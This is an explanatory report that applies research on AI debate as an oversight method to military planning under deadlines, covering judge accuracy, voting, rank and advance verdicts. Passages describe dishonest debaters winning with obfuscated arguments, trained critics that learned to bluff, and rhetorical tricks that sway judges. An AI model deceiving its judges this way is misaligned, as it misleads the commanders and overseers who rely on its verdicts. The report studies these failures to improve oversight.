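The result of the battle wouldn't show whether the staff chose the better plan. The northern plan was the right choice, but it still fails half the time. If the two plans succeed or fail independently, there is a one in five chance that the northern plan would fail where the southern plan would have worked. To tell a 50% plan from a 40% plan with the usual limits on error, the staff would need to try each about 385 times. They could do that only in a simulation, and its assumptions about the enemy may be exactly what the two advisers disagree about.

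The enemy's reactions cause a further difficulty. Suppose the chance of success depends on which crossing the enemy guards.

| | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 30% | 80% |
| Cross in the south | 70% | 20% |

Neither crossing is better in itself, so the honest side in a debate over which to use has no fixed answer to defend. If the enemy can predict the verdict, the commander's chance of success is 30% or 20%, depending on the crossing. Tossing a coin gives 50% whatever the enemy does. The advisers can still usefully argue about the numbers in the table, or about where the enemy's guns are now.

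Choosing between plans can also require a value judgment. Suppose the northern crossing has a ten-point better chance of success than the southern one but would probably lead to 40 more deaths. The advisers can dispute the figure of 40, but neither has evidence to quote on whether the better chance is worth the extra deaths, so the more persuasive adviser may simply win. The commander should decide how to weigh casualties against success before the debate starts, and tell the advisers.

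### AI judges without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks skill rather than information. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the advisers, and four AI models played the judge. The researchers used nine sets of 128 questions. Three sets had a text that only the advisers could read. The other six covered subjects including mathematics, logic, science and images, and in these the judge saw everything the advisers saw.

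Debate beat ordinary consultancy, but beating judges who answer without advice is a harder test. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than without it, though judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On text-only questions where nothing was hidden, the results varied.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
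| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The researchers consider the middle two rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which had no extra knowledge to offer. In those rows, debate seems to help slightly or not at all. On questions with images, the difference between debate and answering directly could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

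Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from the harm a bad single adviser does. A commander who can see the map, the engineers' figures and the state of the brigade might judge about as well without either procedure. Kenton's group suspects its AI judges were at a disadvantage in debates because companies train models to answer questions and seldom to judge arguments. It proposes training judges for the task.

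The group also found less benefit from persuasive debaters than Khan's group had. Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters when a text was hidden. When nothing was hidden, a debater's strength made less difference to how often they won and how accurate the judge was.

Kenton's group then tested advisers that choose their side. In open consultancy, the single adviser argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. In open debate, the first adviser does the same, and a second must argue for the other answer. The first adviser chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text-only questions and 71% of those with images.

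In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but also rejected a few more right ones. The first adviser was usually right, so these two effects roughly cancelled for the strongest judge on questions with no hidden text. Weaker judges did worse in open debate, as did judges of the hidden-text questions.

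This follows from how often the first adviser is right. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, an opponent who lowers the judge's accuracy on good answers by one percentage point must raise it on bad answers by more than five points (0.84/0.16) to keep overall accuracy the same. If the adviser is right 71% of the time, about two and a half points are enough. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A commander who would lose a brigade by accepting a bad plan, but only a few hours by rejecting a good one, could reasonably want the opponent even if overall accuracy fell.

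### Is the critic better than the judge?

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues helps explain these mixed results. A critic helped in three of their five combinations of models, the ones where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could.

In all five combinations, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone could not explain why debate made a difference in only three. In the two where debate had no effect, the critic and the unaided judge scored within about a point of each other.

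The researchers also found that those two judges did less of their own checking when there was a critic. Among one judge's correct verdicts, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the three successful combinations, the judge did its own checking at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented faults. If military critics behave the same way, a commander should take a specific objection seriously but give little weight to a critic's finding nothing wrong. However, these critics were not trained to win debates, and the ones that Kenton's group trained in 2026 learned to bluff.

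Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both the critic and the judge before anyone relies on debate. This is easy with computer programs, because the researchers can run each one to see whether it works. A headquarters has no answer key for its plans, so it can't check directly whether the critic outperforms the judge. It could use exercise plans in which the organisers have planted a fault, or score plans on whether they are feasible, as the Air Force did in its DASH exercises. But a critic that spots impossible fuel figures may be no better than the commander at predicting what the enemy will do. Elasky's group lists long-term planning among the uses it hopes for but did not test it.

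Even an answer key can be wrong. When the same researchers ran debates on another set of programming problems, they noticed from the transcripts that some of the official tests did not match the written instructions, and they corrected the set. A debate might similarly help a staff notice that its criteria for a good plan do not match what the commander wants.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

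The 2018 proposal used a prime-counting game as an illustration. Alice gives a false total, and Bob says which half of her count is wrong. This works only if Bob knows which half. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happens when he doesn't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is a debate about whether a very large number has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that proves it does but doesn't reveal what they are. The dishonest debater replies that there is no such factor below some number X, and none above it. One of those two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and that can take an impractical amount of computing.

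Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because a judge could understand that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their experiments with people, in which debaters on physics questions could build the same kind of argument without any such clue for the judge. In their recipe for building one, a debater starts with a smaller claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then supports it with another chosen in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

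The judge then faces a long argument in which every step looks fine. One side says there is a flaw somewhere and the other says there isn't. But honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest critic can claim that they also contain a flaw somewhere.

A military plan can easily take this form. Suppose the northern crossing works only if 300 estimates are all correct. If each independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that they all are. If each has a 99.8% chance, that falls to 55%. No officer can tell by looking at a fuel estimate whether its chance of being right is 99.99% or 99.8%. In some of the physics arguments, the judge similarly had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

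They also point out that an expert can be right without being able to set out the reasons in steps a layperson could check. This is a particular problem for experienced commanders and staff officers, who often judge a situation by its likeness to ones they have seen before. A colonel who has seen many crossings go wrong may sense that this one will too, and still lose the argument to a planning system that sets out its case in 300 orderly steps.

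### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the two sides have different jobs and the honest critic no longer has to locate the flaw.

1. The prover breaks its main claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
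4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and more points when the error is larger. The rules also compare the estimator's probabilities from one round to the next, so the estimator risks a penalty if it changes them.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points too low and the prover gains little. The estimator can therefore avoid accepting the conclusion without identifying the false claim.

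Under several assumptions, the researchers prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without needing vastly more computing power.

The main requirement is stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the main conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. A plan that fails if any one of three bridges fails has a ρ of 3, while a plan that needs any two of the three has a ρ of 1.5. The number of training debates needed before the system learns anything from the rewards grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is 243 for the first plan and about 8 for the second, before other factors. A plan with spare bridges is therefore easier to check by this method, as well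 as safer to carry out.

The honest prover must also know the right answer to every smaller claim, and the person at the end must judge the last claim correctly. Each step can contain only a few claims, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims in the step. That factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee covers averages over many debates, so any single verdict may be wrong.

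An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. The result is still purely theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

The assumption about the last claim is the hardest for a commander to meet, because nobody can check whether the enemy will counterattack tomorrow the way an engineer can inspect a bridge. The method also rejects true conclusions when the only arguments for them are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when training an AI system. But a brigade that rejects every plan supported only by fragile arguments may stay where it is, which can be the most dangerous choice.

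### When both advisers believe the same thing

In many of these experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model, so they were equally skilled but had the same gaps in knowledge. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The researchers gave one copy the right answer, so one side always argued for the truth. Nobody can do this in a debate between plans when there is no answer key. If the model wrongly believes that the enemy has no artillery within range of the river, both copies may build their cases on that belief, and the judge will never hear it challenged.

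Suppose a planner makes a fatal mistake in 20% of its plans, and a critic misses 30% of the mistakes. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the planner's, 6% of plans contain a fatal mistake that nobody catches. If half of the planner's mistakes come from a false assumption that the critic shares, the critic misses all of those, and the figure rises to 13%. These numbers are invented, but a headquarters could estimate its own by planting faults in exercise plans and comparing how many are missed by a copy of the planner and by a model from another company.

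An AI judge may add to the problem. Kenton's group noticed that its Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than that model's general ability would suggest, and speculates that models favour writing from their own model family. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that dishonest debaters may be able to win by exploiting the kind of mistake a judge makes consistently.

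As a precaution, the staff could use two different models, although models trained on much the same internet text may still share assumptions. Before the debate, the staff could also ask each model separately to list the assumptions its preferred plan depends on. The debate probably won't test an assumption that appears on both lists, so an officer should check it.

### Disagreement in human groups

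Management researchers were studying how groups choose strategies long before AI debate existed. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, which is closer to AI debate, one side argues for a plan and the other for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which the decision rests on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Of these methods, the expert approach is the most similar to a single adviser who chooses which answer to defend.

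In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk sum up more than 20 years of research and write that both techniques improved group performance over the expert approach. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) report in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that earlier research had found the same advantage over consensus. In their own data, groups that used either technique produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

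These results are encouraging because the tasks were plans with no answer key, but the lack of an answer key also limits what the results prove. When nobody carries out a recommendation, its "quality" is how good it looks to its graders. They can spot a missing cost or a careless assumption, but they can't tell whether the strategy would have worked.

*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) came a little closer to measuring results by having business students and experienced managers play a management game. Dialectical inquiry left groups in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. Satisfaction doesn't show whether a plan is right, but a commander who hates a procedure will probably stop using it.

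The two techniques may also differ in speed. In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans than groups using dialectical inquiry (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

### Does the critic have to mean it?

In AI debate, the experimenter usually tells each side what to argue. Research on people suggests that assigned disagreement works less well than sincere disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others agreed with a low award. In some groups, another person argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The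 arguments were the same word for word. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many repeated what others had said.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they counted and graded the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than three versions of devil's advocacy, including one where the group knew the advocate really believed the assigned position.

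Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers, whom they tested in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports their first choice, and groups whose members truly disagreed resisted this tendency better than groups that used a devil's advocate.

These experiments measured people's thoughts, ideas and search for information, which should help a group find the right answer but don't guarantee it. None tested whether people reached the truth. It is also unclear how the results apply to an AI critic, since officers may not see any AI system as sincere.

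If a critic is free to agree, the commander can learn something from whether it objects, even if the critic isn't sincere. If it must oppose every plan, the commander can learn only from the content of its objections. Suppose a critic that may agree objects to 70% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If one plan in five is bad, an objection raises the chance that this plan is bad from 20% to 64%, before the commander reads the argument.

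### An experiment that had a right answer

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether groups reached the correct answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers gave each student only some of this information, selected so that C looked worse than the others. A group could identify C as the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

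| Members' first choices | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The second row is directly relevant to the unlisted third plan. People who disagreed about which wrong candidate to choose found the right one more often than people who agreed, even though none of them had favoured it at first. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and disagreement of this kind had not helped in an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus. Still, the result suggests that a debate between two poor plans could lead somebody to notice a better one, as long as the judge is allowed to choose it.

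The third row shows how much more it helps if somebody argues for the right option from the start. Few students preferred C, so the researchers could not assign students to these groups entirely at random, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed. But they also brought up more of the relevant information (71% compared with 54%), which seems to be the main reason they did better. Two copies of one AI model that have read the same reports have no separate information to combine, so they may gain less from disagreeing. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept the older research showing that assigned conflict improves decisions, including a 1990 review by Schwenk, but they warn that the orderly procedure may have helped as much as the disagreement.

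### Team B

The best-known attempt to settle a military question with a rival team took place in 1976. According to *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, CIA director George Bush approved an experiment in which outside experts assessed the same highly classified data that the agencies used for their yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The outsiders became known as Team B, and the people who wrote the official estimate as Team A.

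In one respect this was a better test than the CIA's meeting about Curveball, because the challengers could see the evidence. But Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that part of its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious. That is a test of persuasiveness, and a skilled debater can often make a good case for a false answer, as happened when judges chose wrongly in Michael's and Khan's experiments. This part of the task also left out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest.

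The disagreement was probably sincere, since Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that Team B's members were hardliners. Nemeth's research suggests that sincere critics stimulate better thinking than assigned ones, but choosing critics for their opinions makes their conclusions easy to predict.

The exercise did not measure which team was more accurate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) examined the episode, and three senators added separate views. The Bulletin article discusses whether Team B contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s, but a rival team can influence policy whether or not it is right.

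Some of the dispute could have been settled by later events. A forecast of how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy by a certain year can be compared with the actual number, while a claim about its ultimate objectives is much harder to check. A commander could likewise ask both advisers for forecasts that the staff can soon verify, such as the chance that the enemy moves artillery to the river by midnight.

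A simple contest between forecasters rewards exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an event with a true chance of 98%, where one adviser says 98% and another says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule like the one Michael's group used for its judges, the honest adviser does better, averaging about −0.14 to the exaggerator's −0.27. After a season of exercises, commanders could tell from such scores which system's forecasts about the enemy deserve more weight.

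## Which forms of debate could fit inside a deadline?

A commander with ten minutes could read a finished AI debate, and several officers could read it separately and vote in the same time. With less time, the staff would have to hold the debate in advance or limit it to a single disputed fact. Experiments support reading and voting, though their judges did not face deadlines set by an enemy. Nobody appears to have tested debates held in advance, or having staff officers judge on a commander's behalf.

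### A finished transcript or a live exchange

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could question the debaters after each round. Under a deadline, the finished transcript is easier to use. AI systems can write it while the commander is busy, and the staff know roughly how long it will take to read. In the interactive version, judges had to write their questions and then wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. The waits alone add one to two minutes to a three-round debate.

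Each version had only about 240 judgements, so the true difference could be around six percentage points either way. If questions help, the benefit is probably small, at least for judges who know nothing about the subject.

Unlike the stories in the experiment, however, a transcript can go out of date. Suppose the planner and the critic argue at midnight about whether the northern bridge can carry tanks, and the enemy shells the bridge at two. The verdict is then worthless, even if the judge weighed the arguments well. The staff could attach a short list of the facts the winning case depends on, with the time each was reported, and rerun the debate if any of those facts changes.

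Readers of finished transcripts can also fall for rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring the reader on early information, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Judges therefore chose a side about 17 points more often when it used the tricks than when its opponent did.

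That figure may be too high for an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or the jargon. An officer in a headquarters could accidentally create the same problem by tidying up one side's speeches before passing the transcript on. Both debaters should see the final wording and be able to answer it.

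### Several officers can vote

Khan's group also tested several ways of combining different judges' answers to the same question. Between four and eight people had judged each question under each procedure. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges, and with up to six votes they raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

In the simplest of these methods, each judge divides 100 points between the two answers, and the answer with more points wins. Suppose one officer is 95% sure of the northern crossing and two others are each 60% sure of the southern one. The north gets 95 + 40 + 40 = 175 points and the south gets 125, so the north wins even though two of the three officers preferred the south.

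In Carro and colleagues' study, most of the gain in the accuracy of weighted votes came from the debate, not the voting. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate. Their weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% (47 groups) after it. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%), while single judges from a largely overlapping pool were right 61.3% of the time.

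Voting helped less in this study partly because the judges were less accurate. If three judges are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Study | One judge after debate | Three unrelated judges (calculated) | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 96% | 95–98%, up to six judges, weighted |
| Carro and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 63% simple, 65% weighted |

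By the same formula, a group is less accurate than its members when p is below 50%. In Carro's groups where most members began with a false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. If a whole staff shares the commander's mistaken assumption, a vote will make the mistake look better supported than it is.

The two studies also differed in what the voters read. Each of Khan's judges read a separately generated debate, even when several judges had the same question. The honest debater might have missed the deciding passage in one debate but found it in another. Khan and colleagues leave open whether voting helped by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

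The distinction matters because in about two-thirds of the debates that judges got wrong in that experiment, the honest debater had used evidence poorly. Suppose mistakes of that kind would mislead everyone who read the same transcript, and only the remaining third were errors by individual judges. The majority verdict of three officers sharing one transcript would then be right about 91% of the time, instead of 96%. In a test with an AI judge, using the majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points.

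A headquarters should therefore generate a fresh debate for each officer. This takes more computing but no more reading, and three officers who each need nine minutes still finish in nine minutes if they work at the same time. Separate debates would not help if the AI systems had never received the report that settles the question, because every debate would leave it out.

### Discussion and rank

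The one direct test of letting judges talk before they vote, as officers may want to do, found no benefit. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read debates and then discuss them in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Eighty of them were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards. Among those who had started with a false general belief, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100 during the discussion, while accuracy stayed at 48%.

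These people had all read the same material, so they had few new facts to share. In the airline-pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt's group, by contrast, each student had information the others lacked. When time is short, officers could skip the general discussion and report only facts the debate left out.

Rank is a bigger worry, and there is little evidence about it. None of the human judges in these experiments outranked another or had a career at stake. The nearest evidence comes from Carro's panels, each made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to which the researchers had assigned different beliefs. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

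Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most members had been assigned a true belief. The members were copies of a language model, with no superior officer to fear, so these figures are little evidence of how often officers would give in to pressure to agree. But a commander can at least avoid demanding a unanimous recommendation.

Deference could make a group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose a commander and two staff officers would each be right 88% of the time on their own. If their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right 96% of the time. If each officer copies the commander's answer half the time, that falls to 90%. If they always copy it, the majority is right 88% of the time, the same as the commander alone.

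The officers should therefore write down their verdicts before anyone speaks, and the commander should give a view last. The voting results in both studies came from verdicts that people had given alone. Weighting votes by confidence would let a senior officer who always claims to be 95% sure outvote two hesitant juniors. Past accuracy in exercises would be a safer basis for the weights.

### Acting only on confident verdicts

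A commander might act on a debate only when the judge is reasonably sure. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%. At these rates, a commander facing 100 decisions would act on 65 judgements, about 61 of them right, and set aside 35, about 27 of which would also have been right.

| Judge's confidence | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
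|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 65 | 61 | 4 |
| Below 75% | 35 | 27 | 8 |

The commander acts on 65 decisions, gets four wrong and defers the other 35. If the commander had to decide those 35 immediately, about 77% of the verdicts would be right.

Deferring a decision is useful only if somebody uses the time to learn more. Suppose the staff can thoroughly check 35 of the 100 decisions. By checking the ones with low confidence, they would find eight of the 12 mistakes, compared with about four if they picked decisions at random. But a check that raised accuracy on the low-confidence decisions from 77% to 94% would be worthwhile only if the delay cut a correct plan's chance of success by less than about 18%.

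A commander who has no time to defer decisions must act on all 100 verdicts, including the 12 that are wrong. The confidence rating matters only if low confidence leads to a different action, such as choosing the plan that would do less harm if it were wrong. Suppose wrongly choosing the bold plan does harm L, and wrongly choosing the cautious plan does harm M. The commander should choose the bold plan only if its chance of being right is above L/(L + M). If the first mistake is three times as harmful as the second, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

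That chance has to be estimated from the judge's record, which may not match the judge's stated confidence. When judges in Khan's experiment reported less than 75% confidence, they were still right about 77% of the time. With judges like them, a commander who rejected the bold plan whenever the judge favoured it hesitantly would, on average, be too cautious.

Other judges could lead a commander into the opposite mistake. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 74.0% when they excluded verdicts with confidence below 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 left 27.6% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were wrong.

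Training may explain part of the difference. Khan's judges first practised with a scoring rule meant to reward accurate confidence, but many thought the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. The judges then spent one to two hours on a calibration game, in which players learn how often they are right at each level of confidence. A headquarters could train its officers this way before an operation, but officers who have learned how reliable they are on familiar exercises may still misjudge a kind of attack they have never seen.

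Low confidence could also be a signal to call in more judges. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would raise accuracy on the 35 doubtful decisions from 77% to about 87%, which is about three more correct decisions. The gain would probably be smaller, because judges tend to find the same questions hard. The second and third officers would also need another nine minutes, unless they read their debates at the same time as the first.

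### A compulsory reply

Michael and colleagues suggested an extra round for judges who stop too soon. In their human debates, it could have corrected at most about eight of the judges' mistakes. If it had corrected all eight and caused no new ones, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. The benefit would probably be smaller, since a further reply can also be wrong or unconvincing.

The extra round takes little time. With speeches of up to 150 words, as in Khan's debates, the judge needs a little over a minute to read both sides' replies, and the systems need up to a minute to write them. The rule is also easy to enforce. Liu and colleagues' website did not accept a verdict until the judge had opened every speech and spent a minimum time on each.

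Hurried judges may need the solver's reply most. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge in 2026, allowing the reply made the solutions almost as accurate as they were with the normal judge and no reply. No one has repeated this with people.

A compulsory reply is useful only if the debaters have something relevant to add. If the situation has changed and neither system has received the new report, another round only delays the order. The same is true if the staff know that the commander has already decided and treat the reply as a formality. If a threat will arrive in four minutes, there may be no time to require a reply.

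### A debate reduced to one step

In theory, a judge can settle a long debate by reading almost none of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of information a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. In their method, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other names a single step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

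For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The log₂(s) bits identify the disputed step, and the other three give its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the judge therefore needs about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount a judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

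A commander with two minutes could use the same idea. The screen would show one disputed estimate, such as the weight the northern bridge can bear, with a sentence from each debater instead of a transcript. An engineer would then settle the question. The time required would depend on how long it takes to reach the engineer, and the theory does not count that delay.

The proof assumes flawless debaters and a judge who can check the disputed step with certainty, so it doesn't cover a critic who suspects a mistake but cannot locate it. It also assumes the judge can look up the true inputs. After a surprise attack, last night's reports may no longer describe the battlefield, so a plan can follow correctly from them and still be wrong. The critic should therefore be free to challenge an input as out of date, as well as the reasoning.

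### Officers who judge for the commander

A commander who cannot spare nine minutes could have staff officers judge the debate. They could read it while the commander does other work, and the commander would need less than a minute to take in their verdict. Delegation also lets a headquarters use its best judges, although secrecy may leave few to choose from.

The staff could find good judges without an answer key. Khan's group, which had selected its judges partly for agreeing with one another, later found that ranking them by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Selecting by agreement is risky in a staff that defers to rank, because the officer who agrees most often may just be the most obedient. It would also count against an officer who alone spotted a flaw. Exercises with planted mistakes would be a better test.

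The choice of judge may matter less in debate than in consultancy. In Khan's experiments, accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate, mainly because some people were much worse than others at catching a dishonest consultant. This would help a headquarters that has to use whichever officer is free.

But if an officer judges the debate for the commander, the commander again hears from only one adviser, who probably knows which plan the commander prefers. Judges in the experiments had no superior to please. The staff could label the plans A and B and hide who favours which, though in a small headquarters people would often guess.

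The report should therefore tell the commander which side won, how the officers voted, how sure they were and what the losing side's best objection was. At the CIA's meeting about Curveball, the official who summarised the argument played down the doubts, and the people who relied on the summary could not tell how serious those doubts were.

Delegated judges can also miss changes that only the commander knows about. If the commander has just learned that a neighbouring brigade is retreating, the officers may be judging a debate about the wrong problem.

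### Debating plans before they are needed

The staff can save the most time by holding the debate days before the decision. They could debate which crossing to use if the northern bridge falls, or if the enemy moves artillery to the river, and record a verdict for each case. Then they only have to check which case applies when the decision is due. An early debate also takes place before the commander has announced a plan, when junior officers may find it easier to object.

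The number of situations to judge doubles with each yes-or-no fact about the enemy. Three facts produce eight situations, which would take one judge 80 minutes at ten minutes each. Six facts produce 64, which would take nearly 11 hours. The staff would have to choose the most likely or most dangerous situations and leave the rest without a verdict.

An enemy seeking surprise will look for those situations. The staff might then apply the verdict from the most similar case, but there is little reason to expect it to fit. When people in Carro's study read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology, they did not do clearly better than guessing.

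The staff should therefore record with each advance verdict when it stops applying. For example, they might write that the brigade should cross in the north if engineers have inspected the bridge since the last shelling and no enemy guns are within range. An officer can check two conditions much faster than a commander can judge a new debate. If either fails, the staff should treat the choice as open, even if they have rehearsed the northern crossing for a week. A commander who has grown confident in the plan may find this hard, since judges in Rahman's study who were confident but wrong seldom changed their minds.

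For the shortest deadlines, the staff can debate a general rule instead of a plan. Officers on a ship like the Vincennes could argue months ahead about how much weight to give the fact that an aircraft is climbing in a civilian air corridor. The captain could then apply the answer in seconds, provided the crew read the altitude correctly.
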